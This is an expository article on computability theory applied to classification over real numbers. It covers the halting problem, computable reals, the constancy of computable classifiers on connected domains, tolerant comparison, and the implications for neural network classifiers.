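# Non-computable classification problems on the real numbers

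## What it means for an algorithm to label a real-valued input

A classification problem on the real numbers assigns one of finitely many labels to each input, which is a real number or a list of real numbers. For example, it might label a temperature and a pressure "safe" or "unsafe", or label the brightness values of a photograph with the name of an animal. Many such problems are non-computable, meaning that no algorithm outputs the correct label on every input, however much data, time or memory it has. This limit comes from the problem itself, so it applies equally to hand-written programs and trained neural networks. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, cannot be expected to get around a problem's computability restrictions.

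### The halting problem

Computability theory studies what algorithms can do in principle. It works with the Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, one step at a time. The number of steps is also unlimited, so a task that no Turing machine can do is beyond every actual digital computer too. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by following fixed rules, so "no algorithm" means "no Turing machine".

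The best-known problem that no Turing machine can solve is the halting problem, which involves deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program that is still running after a year could stop later or run forever.

No algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops. Suppose that an algorithm H could do this, always stopping with a correct answer. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H answers that p stops, and D stops if H answers that p runs forever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers about it, so H is wrong in either case and cannot exist.

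Textbooks usually credit the halting theorem to Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, but the name "halting problem", and apparently the first statement of the theorem, come from a 1958 book by Martin Davis, according to Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*. Turing's machines printed the digits of a number without end, and a machine that stopped was considered defective. The logician Stephen Kleene reversed this convention in lectures from 1941 and in a 1952 book, so that a good machine was one that halts, as Petzold (2007) recounts in *Turing and the Halting Problem*. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, reach what they call a nuanced conclusion. Turing did explicitly claim that Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem*, the search for a mechanical method that decides which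 formulas of logic are provable, has no solution. Nobody disputes the halting theorem itself, and Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, led a theorem-proving program through a proof of it.

### Real numbers as streams of approximations

A program is a finite piece of text, so a machine can receive the whole of it. Most real numbers have no such finite text. The decimal expansion of the square root of 2 never ends or repeats, and *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations* (Fono, Wedlich and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a Turing machine cannot operate directly on an infinite object. The machine can only work with finite approximations.

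The standard way to give an algorithm a real number x is to supply a name of x, which is a sequence of rational numbers whose k-th member lies within 2^-k of x. For example, repeated halving produces a name of the square root of 2. The root lies between 1 and 2. Since 1.5 squared is 2.25, which is more than 2, the root lies between 1 and 1.5. Since 1.25 squared is 1.5625, which is less than 2, it lies between 1.25 and 1.5, and so on. After k halvings the interval has length 2^-k, and its left end is a valid k-th approximation. The name begins 1, 1.25, 1.375, 1.375, 1.40625. Every step needs only the multiplication and comparison of fractions. The same number has other names, such as the sequence of right ends of the intervals.

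A real number is computable if some algorithm can approximate it to any requested precision or, equivalently, if some algorithm produces a name of it. The numbers of everyday mathematics are computable, including π, e and every real root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Most real numbers are not computable, because there are only countably many programs, so all but countably many real numbers have no program that approximates them (Braverman and Cook, 2008, *Computing over the Reals*).

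The halting problem gives an example. Number all programs 0, 1, 2, ..., each with its input built in, and let h be the sum of 2^-i over every i for which program i halts. Run all the programs side by side, and add 2^-i to a running total whenever program i stops. The total increases towards h, but it is not a name of h, because it comes with no bound on its distance from h, and no algorithm can provide one. Once the total is within less than 2^-i of h, program i has either stopped already or never will, since adding 2^-i would push the total past h. An algorithm that produced a name of h would therefore solve the halting problem. Brattka (2016) recounts in *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* that Turing noted without proof that an increasing, bounded, computable sequence can have a non-computable limit, and that Ernst Specker published a proof in 1949 using a sequence of this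 type.

An algorithm that takes real numbers as inputs has to start from approximations, given as fractions with error bounds, rather than from digits. Digits seem more natural, and Turing used them at first before correcting himself in 1937. Avigad and Brattka (2012), in *Computability and analysis*, explain the difficulty with a stream of approximations that begins 1/2, 1/2, 1/2. The first binary digit after the point is 1 if the number is slightly above 1/2 and 0 if it is slightly below, and later approximations may still fall on either side. Every computable number has a program that produces its digits, but no single algorithm converts every program that produces approximations into one that produces digits.

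### Functions that a machine can compute

A function from real numbers to real numbers is Borel-Turing computable if one Turing machine turns every name of an input into a name of the output. For example, doubling is computable. To produce member k of a name of 2x, the machine doubles member k+1 of the name of x. That member lies within 2^-(k+1) of x, so its double lies within 2^-k of 2x, as required. The same machine works for every x and every name of x.

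Braverman and Cook work through how to compute e^x on the interval from -1 to 1, outputting a fraction within 2^-n of the true value. The machine adds up the terms of the series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + ... up to the power n, which leaves an error below 2^-(n+1) if n is at least 4. It reads x to within 2^-(n+4), which adds an error of at most 2^-(n+2), and rounding may add another 2^-(n+2). These three bounds add up to 2^-n. The program first works out how precisely it needs to know x to produce the requested output, then reads x to that precision. For e^(e^x - 1) it would read x to within 2^-(n+8).

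This freedom to read ahead is easy to miss in the definition that Boche, Fojtik and colleagues use. It fits in one line: for every computable x and every sequence of rationals q_k that represents x, the sequence M(q_k) must represent f(x), where M is the machine. On a quick reading, M receives one rational, returns one rational and forgets the rest. That cannot be what they mean. Take the square-root function, the input 2 and the name 2, 2, 2, and so on. A machine that handled each rational separately would return the same fraction every time, and a constant sequence of fractions does not converge to the square root of 2. The square root would count as non-computable. Their own remark after the definition describes a machine that takes in a whole sequence of ever better approximations, and Fono and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the classification paper, spell the mechanism out: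 the machine receives the desired precision n, consults approximations of the input, and outputs a rational within 2^-n of f(x). (The one-line version also accepts sequences that converge at any computable rate. Given the rate, a machine can skip ahead in such a sequence until it has a name in the sense used here.)

*Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete* (2010) points out that when a machine writes an approximation of the output, it has read the input only to some finite precision. Every Borel-Turing computable function is therefore continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the input changes the output as little as one likes. Labels cannot change gradually, so a classifier on an interval is computable only if it gives every point the same label.

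Boche, Fojtik and colleagues also use a broader notion, named after the mathematicians Stefan Banach and Stanisław Mazur. A sequence of real numbers x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on is computable if a single program, given k and n, outputs a rational within 2^-n of x_k. The square roots of 1, 2, 3 and so on form such a sequence. A function is Banach-Mazur computable if it turns every computable sequence into a computable sequence. Doubling qualifies because a program can compute each term of the original sequence to one more bit of precision and double the result. Requiring only that the function send each computable number to a computable number would be too weak, since any function whose only values are 1 and 2 does that.

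Every Borel-Turing computable function is Banach-Mazur computable, but Oliver Aberth proved that the converse is false. Banach-Mazur computability, the weaker notion, is useful mainly for negative results. A function that is not Banach-Mazur computable is not computable in any of the usual senses, so proving this is stronger than proving only that the function is not Borel-Turing computable.

### Computable inputs and inputs from an oracle

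Papers differ on whether the input itself must be a computable number. The definition of Boche, Fojtik and colleagues requires this, so the machine has to succeed on every computable x, and its behavior on other inputs does not matter. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) makes the same choice and describes the representation of the input as part of the algorithm. The alternative is to give the machine an oracle, an outside source that returns an approximation of x to any requested precision in one step and need not be implemented by a program. A function is oracle computable if one machine handles every real input in this way, whether or not the input is computable.

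A function can be computable under one notion but not the other. Aberth constructed a function that an algorithm can evaluate at every computable number, with ever steeper peaks that accumulate at a non-computable number. The peaks don't prevent evaluation at the computable numbers, because the point where they accumulate is not one of them. But the function has no continuous extension to the whole line, so no oracle machine can compute an extension.

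Neither choice matches a physical sensor very well. The temperature of a room may not be a computable number, which is a reason to use the oracle. But an oracle delivers any precision on demand, and Boche, Fojtik and colleagues point out that typical applications cannot assume such a source. The choice matters less for impossibility results. An oracle machine that handled all real inputs would also handle the computable ones, so a proof that no machine succeeds on the computable inputs rules out the oracle machine too. A third option, a machine that stores real numbers exactly, makes a much bigger difference, but Braverman and Cook consider approximation the more accurate model of how computers solve problems over the reals.

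The mathematics behind these definitions predates the electronic computer. Around 1912, the French mathematician Émile Borel called a number computable if one can obtain a rational within 1/n of it for any given n. He also observed that one cannot in general know in advance whether two computable numbers are equal, and that a computable function must be continuous. Borel had no exact notion of an algorithm. Turing supplied one in 1936, in a paper whose official subject was the computable real numbers. He also announced a theory of computable functions of a real variable, which Avigad and Brattka say was left to his successors. Banach and Mazur lectured on their version in Lviv in January 1937, but the war delayed its publication. In the 1950s, Andrzej Grzegorczyk in Poland and Daniel Lacombe in France developed the approximation-based definition of a computable function, and Henry Gordon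 Rice proved Borel's remark about equality. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards later showed that a computable wave can evolve into a non-computable one under the wave equation, and Klaus Weihrauch's school developed the study of names into a systematic theory. The field is now called computable analysis.

### Classifiers and decidable sets

A classifier is a function from a set D of real vectors, its domain, to finitely many labels 1, 2, ..., C. For greyscale images of height h and width w, the domain might be all lists of h × w real numbers between 0 and 255. The ground truth is the classifier that gives every input its correct label. A trained network followed by a rule that picks a label is another classifier on the same domain, and its makers hope it agrees with the ground truth.

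Labels are whole numbers, so an output less than 1/2 away from the correct label rounds to that label. An algorithm that approximates a classifier this closely at every input can therefore compute it exactly by rounding, so no algorithm can approximate a non-computable classifier this closely at every input.

A classifier with two labels is determined by the set of inputs with label 1. This set is decidable if an algorithm always halts and correctly determines whether the input belongs to it. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues give the example of a domain made up of the open intervals (0, 1) and (2, 3), where inputs in the lower interval have label 1 and inputs in the upper one have label 2. The machine reads an approximation within 1/4 of the input and compares it with 1.5. The approximation is below 1.25 for inputs in the lower interval and above 1.75 for inputs in the upper one, so the comparison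 gives the correct label. This method works because the domain has a gap between the intervals, so the machine never has to label a number close to 1.5.

A set is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts and outputs "yes" on every member and never outputs "yes" on a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. The set of halting programs is semi-decidable, because an algorithm can run a program and output "yes" when it stops. The set of positive real numbers is also semi-decidable. The machine reads the number's name term by term and halts with "yes" as soon as the k-th term exceeds 2^-k, since the number must then be positive. This eventually happens for every positive number, but it never happens on input 0, so the machine runs forever.

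The classification paper's formal definition of semi-decidability also needs care. Under this definition, a set A is semi-decidable if some computable function, defined on a set of inputs that includes A, gives 1 on A and 0 on the rest of that set. Read literally, this makes every set semi-decidable, because the function can be defined on A alone and always give 1. The paper then states the intended meaning in words: a machine must recognise every member of A in finite time but may run forever on other inputs. This version is correct provided that the machine accepts no non-members.

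A classifier is computable exactly when, for each label, the set of inputs with that label is semi-decidable within the domain. If the classifier is computable, a procedure can semi-decide each set by computing the input's label and accepting if it matches. Conversely, if all C sets are semi-decidable, an algorithm can run their procedures in parallel on the same input. Every input in the domain has exactly one correct label, so exactly one procedure accepts, and the algorithm outputs the corresponding label.

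Whether inputs must be computable or can come from an oracle also affects which intervals are semi-decidable. Suppose an interval has non-computable end points. If only computable numbers count as inputs, the interval contains the same inputs with or without its end points, and for suitable end points both versions are semi-decidable. If an oracle can supply the end points, the interval that includes them is no longer semi-decidable.

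### Two types of failure

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues sort the failures of algorithms into two types. In a Type 1 failure, no algorithm computes the ground truth, meaning that no single program gives the right label for every input. For any one input, a correct program does exist, since a program can ignore its input and always print the right label for that one. Type 1 failure requires only that every program fail on at least one input, so it doesn't establish how many inputs cause trouble or whether any of them would turn up in practice.

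An earlier preprint under the same title (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) has a stronger definition, in which every algorithm "provides an incorrect solution" to some instance. In the journal version, the algorithm "is not guaranteed to provide a correct solution" to that instance. The later wording is safer because it also covers algorithms that give no answer. The procedure for positive numbers never gives a wrong answer, but it fails as a classifier for "positive" against "not positive" because it gives no answer on the input 0.

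A learning algorithm takes a finite set of examples, each an input with its correct output, and returns a solver, such as the weights of a neural network. A class of problems has a Type 2 failure if, for every learning algorithm, there is a problem in the class for which the algorithm's output is not guaranteed to be a correct solver, whichever data set from that problem it receives. This can happen even when every problem in the class has a computable solver. Again, the problem can depend on the algorithm. Any single problem with a computable solver can be handled by some learning algorithm, if only by one that ignores its data and always returns that solver, but such an algorithm fails on other problems in the class.

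Type 1 failure implies Type 2 failure, since training cannot find a solver that does not exist. The interesting cases of Type 2 failure are those in which a solver exists but training cannot reliably find it.

### Slow problems and unreliable labels

A problem can be computable even if solving it takes impractically long. Take a list of whole numbers and ask whether some of them add up to a given total. Nobody knows a fast general method, and a list of 100 numbers has about 10^30 selections to try. But trying them all would produce the correct label, so the problem is computable. Real-valued problems can be slow in the same way. Fono and colleagues study linear differential equations, which describe, among other things, a simple filter made of a resistor and a capacitor. If the standard conjecture P ≠ NP holds, each such equation, apart from degenerate cases, has an input signal that is quick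 to compute but for which the time needed to obtain n correct digits of the output signal grows faster than any polynomial in n. An algorithm can still compute those digits given enough time. A faster computer or a longer deadline helps with problems like these, but not with a non-computable one. The 2022 paper by Boche and colleagues states that one has to establish that a problem is solvable before it makes sense to ask how efficiently it can be solved.

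Non-computability is different from ambiguity and measurement noise. If two radiologists disagree about a scan and no fact settles the matter, the scan has no single correct label for an algorithm to compute. In a non-computable classification problem, a mathematical definition gives every input one correct label, and the training examples can all be labelled correctly. Measurement noise limits the precision of the input. A sensor accurate only to within 2 units cannot reliably separate the interval from 0 to 1 from the interval from 2 to 3, although that problem is computable and a better sensor would solve it. In a non-computable problem, every machine gives the wrong label or none on at least one input, even if it can read the input to any precision.

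## Deciding whether a number reaches a threshold

A number x between 0 and 1 is "high" if it is at least 0.5 and "low" otherwise. A rough approximation is enough to label a number such as 0.8, but no algorithm labels every x correctly. An algorithm receives x as a name, which is a sequence of fractions whose k-th member lies within 2^-k of x, and it must output a label after reading finitely many of them.

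### What finitely many approximations can settle

Suppose that some machine always halts with the correct label. It must output "high" on the name 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ... of the number 0.5 after reading only finitely many members, say the first 20. The number x = 0.5 - 2^-21, which is about 0.4999995, has the label "low". It lies within 2^-20 of 0.5, so 0.5 is a valid approximation of x in each of the first 20 places. A name of x can therefore begin with twenty copies of 0.5 and then repeat x itself, which is allowed because x is a fraction. The machine reads the same 20 members on this name, so it goes through the same steps and wrongly outputs "high".

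Reading more approximations doesn't help. A machine that reads 1,000 of them before answering is wrong about 0.5 - 2^-1001. A machine that waits until the approximations rule out one of the labels never answers on the input 0.5. Changing the rule so that 0.5 is "low" only moves the errors to the other side of the threshold.

*The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers* (2023) reaches the same limit from a slightly different definition of a computable function. A program receives a fraction q with an error bound η and returns a fraction r with an error bound ε, and f(x) must lie within ε of r for every x within η of q. Suppose 0 stands for "low" and 1 for "high", and the program receives q = 0.5. Some numbers within η of 0.5 then have the value 0 and others have the value 1, however small η is. Both values must lie within ε of r, so ε is at least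 1/2 no matter how precisely the input is measured.

The argument works for every computable classifier at every computable input x. Suppose the machine receives a name of x that is twice as accurate as necessary, so that its k-th member lies within 2^-(k+1) of x. The machine halts after reading no further than the m-th member, for some m. Let y be any input within 2^-(m+1) of x. For every k up to m, the distance from y to the k-th member is at most 2^-(m+1) + 2^-(k+1), which is no more than 2^-k. The members that the machine has read could therefore also begin a name of y, so the machine gives y the same label as x. A computable classifier is therefore constant near every computable input. Schröder (2020), in *Admissibly Represented Spaces and Qcb-Spaces*, proves the general version, that each finite part of the output depends on only a finite part of the input, even when the output is an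 infinite sequence.

Supplying x as decimal digits does not avoid the problem, because no single algorithm can turn every name into digits. Digits also make simple arithmetic non-computable. Schröder gives the example of multiplying by 3, which goes back to Turing. On the input 0.333..., a machine must begin its output with either 0.9 or 1 after reading finitely many 3s. If it writes 0.9, the next digit of the input could be a 4, which would make the product greater than 1. If it writes 1, the next digit could be a 2, which would make the product less than 1.

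Brattka (2000) points out in *Realistic models of computability on the real numbers* that no system of names for the real numbers allows a machine to test whether two of them are equal. Suppose a machine could do this under some system. Given the same name twice, it would answer "equal" after reading a finite beginning of that name, so all names with this beginning must belong to the same number. Every real number would then have a finite text that singles it out, which is impossible because there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many finite texts.

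### Every computable classifier on an interval is constant

The threshold 0.5 is computable, so the machine could be tested on it. If only computable numbers count as inputs, a non-computable threshold can't be used this way. One example is h/2, where h is the non-computable sum that encodes which programs halt. Every computable x lies at some positive distance from h/2, and all numbers closer to x than that have the same label as x. The finite-reading argument alone therefore doesn't rule out a machine that computes the label.

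This example shows a gap in the reasoning of Boche and colleagues about classification. They argue that a computable classifier on a domain such as the interval (0, 1) must be constant because it is continuous and the computable numbers in the domain form a connected set. A set is connected if it cannot be split into two non-empty parts such that all points of the set close enough to a given point are in the same part as that point. The real numbers between 0 and 1 form a connected set, but the computable ones do not, because each of them is either below or above h/2. No countable set of two or more numbers is connected, since some number between two of its members is always missing and the set can be split there.

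The conclusion is still true, but the proof has to use the machine as well as continuity. Suppose that a machine M gives the correct label for every computable number in some interval, and that two of these numbers have different labels. Since the label is constant near each of them, there are also two fractions a < b with different labels. The proof then narrows down where the label changes.

1. Run M on the midpoint of a and b.
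2. If the midpoint has the same label as a, replace a by the midpoint. Otherwise, replace b by the midpoint. In both cases the two ends still have different labels, and the distance between them has halved.
3. Go back to step 1 and continue without end.

The shrinking intervals close in on a single number c. After k rounds, the left end lies within (b - a) × 2^-k of c. The whole procedure, including M, is a program that approximates c to any requested precision, so c is computable. M must therefore give c a label, and that label must be constant in some neighbourhood of c. But after enough rounds, both ends of the interval lie in this neighbourhood, and they have different labels. This is a contradiction, so M cannot exist.

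With the threshold 0.5 and the starting points 0 and 1, the first midpoint is 0.5. It has the label "high", so the right end moves there and stays. The left end moves to 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, and the limit is 0.5. With the threshold h/2, the procedure would produce a name of h/2, which no program can do. As in the proof of the halting theorem, the supposed machine becomes a component of the input that defeats it. (If an oracle can supply every real number as an input, the domain is connected in the ordinary sense and continuity is enough.)

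Mathematicians call this the indecomposability of the continuum. L. E. J. Brouwer proved it in 1928, before Turing machines existed, using intuitionistic mathematics, in which a proof that something exists must provide a way to construct it. Indecomposability implies that if an algorithm can decide a property for every real number, either all real numbers have the property or none do.

### Inputs with many coordinates

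The result extends to lists of numbers. Suppose that the domain contains two computable points p and q and the line segment between them, which consists of the points p + t(q - p) for t from 0 to 1. If a machine computed the classifier, a second machine could take a name of t, compute p + t(q - p) and run the first machine on the result. The second machine would compute a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1. Such a classifier has to be constant, so p and q would have the same label.

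For example, the domain could be all greyscale images of a fixed size whose brightness values are real numbers between 0 and 255, with p a photograph of a cat and q a photograph of a dog. Every point on the segment between p and q is a blend of the two photographs and belongs to the domain. No algorithm computes a ground truth on this domain that labels the two photographs differently. This holds for any image size and any number of labels. It also holds on every open connected domain, since a chain of segments with rational corners joins any two of its points. It can fail on a domain with gaps, such as one that contains photographs but not their blends.

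A trained neural network classifier has the same problem at its last step. Boche and colleagues describe such a classifier as two functions applied in sequence: the network, which is continuous if its activation functions are, and a discontinuous function that turns the network's output into a label. They attribute the non-computability to the second function. For example, a network might compute one score for "cat" and one for "dog", and the classifier picks the label with the higher score. This requires determining whether the difference between the scores reaches 0, which is a threshold problem. Even if a program can compute both scores to any precision, the exact classifier on real-valued images is non-computable unless it gives every image the same label.

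### Singular and invertible matrices

Deciding whether a square matrix is singular is a threshold problem, because a matrix is singular if its determinant is 0 and invertible otherwise. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4 + t) has determinant 1 × (4 + t) - 2 × 2 = t, so it is singular exactly when t = 0. A machine that could tell singular 2 by 2 matrices from invertible ones could therefore decide whether any given number t is 0. No such machine exists, because it would give a computable classifier of t with two labels, which is impossible.

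The distinction matters for solving equations. For example, in the system x + 2y = 3 and 2x + (4 + t)y = 6, subtracting twice the first equation from the second leaves ty = 0. If t is not 0, the only solution is y = 0 and x = 3. If t = 0, any y gives a solution with x = 3 - 2y, so the solutions form a line. With 7 in place of 6, the subtraction leaves ty = 1. Then y is 1,000,000 when t is one millionth and -1,000,000 when t is minus one millionth, and there is no solution when t = 0, so a tiny error in one coefficient can change the answer completely.

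Brattka and Ziegler observe in *Computability of Linear Equations* that programs using rounded arithmetic repeatedly show this kind of instability on badly conditioned inputs. They prove that a machine can compute the space of solutions from the coefficients if and only if the dimension of that space is known in advance. In the example above, one must know whether the solutions form a point or a line. They take the theorem to explain why no stable algorithm can exist under weaker assumptions.

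A guarantee about the input can therefore make a problem solvable. *Semantics, Specification Logic, and Hoare Logic of Exact Real Computation* (Park, Brauße and colleagues, 2024) presents a small programming language for computing with real numbers without rounding errors. One of the example programs finds a determinant by Gaussian elimination, the usual method of clearing out a matrix row by row, and requires the matrix to be invertible. The determinant can be computed without this condition, because it is a sum of products of the entries. But Gaussian elimination has to divide by a non-zero entry at each stage, and the search for one never ends if all the remaining entries are 0, which cannot happen when the matrix is invertible.

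### A label for inputs outside the known classes

Designers often want a classifier to recognise inputs that belong to none of its classes, such as a new kind of object or a badly distorted image. Boche and colleagues show that adding a label for these inputs can make a computable problem non-computable. In the earlier computable example, numbers strictly between 0 and 1 have label 1 and numbers strictly between 2 and 3 have label 2. If every number from -1 to 4 is allowed as an input, and those outside both classes have label 3, the domain is an interval and the classifier is not constant, so no algorithm computes it.

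The difficulty arises at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The number 1, for instance, has label 3, but some numbers arbitrarily close to it have label 1. A machine can confirm that 0.9 belongs to the first class, because a good enough approximation shows that it lies strictly between 0 and 1. But if the input is 1, given by the name 1, 1, 1, ..., no approximation ever excludes the first class. If the classes include their end points, a machine can confirm that 1.1 is outside them, but it can't always confirm that 1 is a member. Including the end points therefore changes which label a machine can't always confirm, but doesn't remove the difficulty. Boche and colleagues conclude that Type 1 failure, in which no algorithm computes the ground truth, is unavoidable in sufficiently general classification problems.

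### The objection that only the boundary fails

An engineer might object that the problem arises only at a few exact values, which rarely occur. "Above 0.5" and "below 0.5" are each semi-decidable, so a machine can run both procedures side by side. It reads the name of x until the k-th member differs from 0.5 by more than 2^-k, then answers "above" or "below" depending on which side of 0.5 that member is. If x is at a distance d from 0.5, the machine answers no later than the first k for which 2^-k is less than d/2. It therefore reads at most 11 members when d is 0.001 and at most 21 when d is one millionth. It never gives a wrong answer, and it fails to answer only when x is exactly 0.5.

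The objection is correct for this example. If the domain excludes 0.5, the machine answers on every input, so the problem is computable. This contradicts a proposition as Boche and colleagues state it, that a classifier is not computable if two of its classes are at distance 0 from each other. The numbers below 0.5 and the numbers above it are at distance 0, but the only point where they meet is not an input. The proposition becomes true if we also require the domain to contain a computable input that has computable inputs of another label arbitrarily close to it.

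Someone waiting for the machine's answer, however, can't tell the input 0.5 from an input very close to it. If 21 members have gone by without an answer, x lies within a millionth of the threshold, and the answer might come with the next member or never. Adding a third label for "exactly 0.5" does not help, because a classifier with three labels on an interval is no more computable than one with two. In the language of Park and colleagues, a comparison of two equal numbers has the value "unknown", which means that the comparison never finishes, so a program cannot observe this value or act on it. *On computable learning of continuous features* (2021) discusses the same choice for learning algorithms. It requires a computable function with finitely many outputs to always answer, and it mentions the alternative of a special value for not halting, which the function may never identify.

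The boundary also matters more in some fields than in others. Brattka points out that numerical analysis deals mostly with continuous problems, where a discontinuous test inside an algorithm does little harm. Heron's method for square roots is an example, since the square root itself is continuous. In computational geometry, the problems themselves are typically discontinuous. One such problem is deciding whether a point belongs to the convex hull of some other points, which is the smallest convex shape containing them. Exact ties are also common in geometry. For example, the midpoint of a square's side lies exactly on the boundary of the convex hull of the square's corners.

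In some problems, one whole class lies on the boundary. The singular matrices are an example. They fill no volume in the space of all matrices, but each has invertible matrices arbitrarily close to it, which one can obtain by adding a small number to each diagonal entry. A machine that is never wrong therefore cannot recognise even one singular matrix from all of that matrix's names.

In an example that Brattka takes from Klaus Weihrauch, every input is on the boundary. The inputs are the numbers x whose square is a fraction, and the task is to decide whether x itself is a fraction. For instance, 3/2 is a fraction and the square root of 2 is not. Every input is on the boundary because each kind of number has numbers of the other kind arbitrarily close to it. A machine that stored real numbers exactly could solve the problem by going through all fractions until one equalled x², then checking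 by whole-number arithmetic whether that fraction is the square of another. Brattka uses the example as evidence against using such machines to model real computers, because neither approximation nor rounded arithmetic can reproduce what this program does.

### Tolerant comparison

For many purposes, the label only has to be correct when x is not too close to the threshold. If we accept either label for any x within a chosen margin of 0.5, say 0.01, a machine can pick a label by reading the seventh member of the name, which lies within 2^-7, or about 0.008, of x. It outputs "high" if this fraction is at least 0.5 and "low" if not. The machine halts on every input, and its answer is always acceptable because x must be above 0.49 if the output is "high" and below 0.51 if it is "low".

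However, the answer may depend on which approximations the machine received. For example, 0.495 and 0.502 are both valid as the seventh member of a name of x = 0.498, but the machine outputs "low" for the first and "high" for the second. The machine therefore doesn't compute a classifier, which would give each number a single label. Schröder describes it as computing a multivalued function, which assigns to each input a set of legitimate results. The machine has to produce one of them, and he notes that the result it produces may depend heavily on the name. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers* calls computations of this kind "non extensional".

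Better programming can't remove this dependence. If a tolerant comparison gave the same answer for every name of the same number, it would compute a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1. That classifier would have to be constant because the interval is indecomposable, but the comparison must answer "low" for 0 and "high" for 1. So every tolerant comparison gives different answers for different names of some number within the margin.

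However, a test can be designed to make errors in only one direction. Brattka describes a test of whether x is less than y, with its precision set by a whole number k. The answer "true" guarantees that x is less than y, while "false" guarantees only that x is greater than y - 1/(k+1). With y = 0.5 and k = 99, every "true" is correct, and a "false" can be wrong only for numbers between 0.49 and 0.5, so 0.5 itself always gets the correct answer. This would suit a pressure limit, where a report that the pressure is below the limit has to be reliable and an occasional false alarm does little harm.

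Such a test can run two semi-decision procedures in parallel, one for "x is less than 0.5" and one for "x is greater than 0.49". At least one of these statements is true for every x, so at least one procedure halts, and the test answers according to whichever finishes first. Park and colleagues explain tolerant comparison this way, with a margin on both sides. Software for exact real arithmetic already offers such operations. For example, iRRAM includes a test of whether a number is positive that allows either answer when the number is within a chosen power of 2 of zero.

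A narrower margin takes more computation, but the amount grows slowly. In the machine model that Brattka developed with Peter Hertling, the precision setting k adds an amount equal to its number of binary digits. This is 7 for k = 99 and 20 for k = 999,999, so reducing the margin from 0.01 to one millionth roughly triples this amount. No finite amount of computation reduces the margin to zero, since that would be the exact comparison.

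Any program that uses the answer must also work with either label. Schröder builds this requirement into his rule for combining multivalued functions. The combination is defined on an input only if the second function accepts every result that the first may give. If the second function had to accept only some of those results, a combination of two computable functions need not be computable. For example, if a controller opens a valve on "high" and keeps it closed on "low", both actions must be safe for every pressure within the margin. A designer who cannot allow this could let the program abstain near the threshold, but the boundary between answering and abstaining is another threshold and needs its own margin.

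## Labels that encode the halting problem

A margin of tolerance helps at a threshold because the problematic inputs all lie close to it. In the next problem, inputs with different labels are never close together, but still no algorithm labels every input correctly.

### Intervals half a unit apart

All programs, each with its input built in, can be numbered 0, 1, 2, and so on. The domain consists of the open intervals from n - 1/4 to n + 1/4 for every whole number n starting at 0. Every number in the interval around n has label 1 if program n halts and label 2 if it runs forever. For example, 7.1 has label 1 if program 7 halts.

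Suppose a machine computed this classifier. We could then find out whether program n halts by running the machine on the name n, n, n, ... of the whole number n and reading the label. This would solve the halting problem, so the machine cannot exist and the classification problem has a Type 1 failure. The argument uses only whole numbers as inputs, so it holds whether or not an oracle may supply non-computable numbers.

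The machine can easily find n from the second member of a name. That member lies within 1/4 of the input, and the input lies less than 1/4 from n, so rounding the member to the nearest whole number gives n. The machine must then answer a question about program n, whose finite text it can read in full, and further approximations of the input don't help with this.

One of the programs checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8, ... in order and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. If this is program g, every number in the interval around g has label 2 if the conjecture is true and label 1 if it is false. Each of these numbers has a single correct label, even if nobody knows which it is.

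The ground truth is also continuous, because any two inputs less than 1/2 apart have the same label. We can extend it to a continuous function on all numbers from 0 upwards by joining the labels of neighbouring intervals with straight lines. Its slope is never steeper than 2, but no machine computes it, since approximating its value at n to within 1/4 would settle whether program n halts. Boche and colleagues trace the failure of neural network classifiers to the discontinuous step from scores to labels. This function has no such step and is still not computable, so continuity, though necessary for computability, does not guarantee it.

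The remedies that work at a threshold therefore don't help here. Accepting either label for inputs within 0.01 of the other class changes nothing, because there are no such inputs. Boche and colleagues discuss another relaxation, in which a machine only has to approximate the distance from an input to a set. Take the set of all n for which program n halts. The distance from n to this set is 0 if program n halts and at least 1 if it doesn't, so an approximation to within 1/4 would again solve the halting problem. They cite a general theorem that a set of natural numbers is decidable exactly when a machine can compute the distance to it.

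Rounding the inputs to whole numbers doesn't make the labels computable either, because it leaves every label unchanged and the domain still contains infinitely many whole numbers. A machine that stores real numbers exactly could solve the threshold problem with one comparison, but it can't solve this one unless its designer builds in a non-computable constant. One such constant is h, the sum of 2^-i over all programs i that halt. Its binary digits show which programs halt.

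Boche and colleagues expect undecidable sets to be much rarer among the natural numbers than among the real numbers, where the inability to test equality is enough to make some sets undecidable. The halting labels are of the rarer kind, because the underlying problem is discrete even though the input is a real number.

### Only one of the labels can be confirmed

Boche and colleagues state in Proposition 3.3 that a classifier is computable exactly when each of its classes is semi-decidable within the domain. The halting labels fail this condition because class 2 is not semi-decidable. Class 1 is semi-decidable, since a procedure can round the input to n, run program n, and accept if the program stops. If class 2 also had such a procedure, running the two in parallel would compute the classifier, which is impossible.

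A procedure that never wrongly accepts a member of class 1 must miss infinitely many intervals of class 2. If it missed only finitely many, we could add those intervals to the program so that it missed none, which is impossible. By comparison, at the threshold 0.5, a machine that never gives a wrong answer has to leave only one input unanswered.

This also limits what mathematicians can prove about the labels. If a formal system proves only true statements about programs and a machine can check its proofs, then a procedure can search through all the proofs and accept n when it finds one showing that program n never halts. The procedure would never accept wrongly, so if every non-halting program had such a proof, it would semi-decide class 2. Infinitely many non-halting programs therefore have no such proof, and the system cannot establish that their correct label is 2. Adding axioms may settle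 some of these cases, but the enlarged system has the same limitation if it still meets both conditions.

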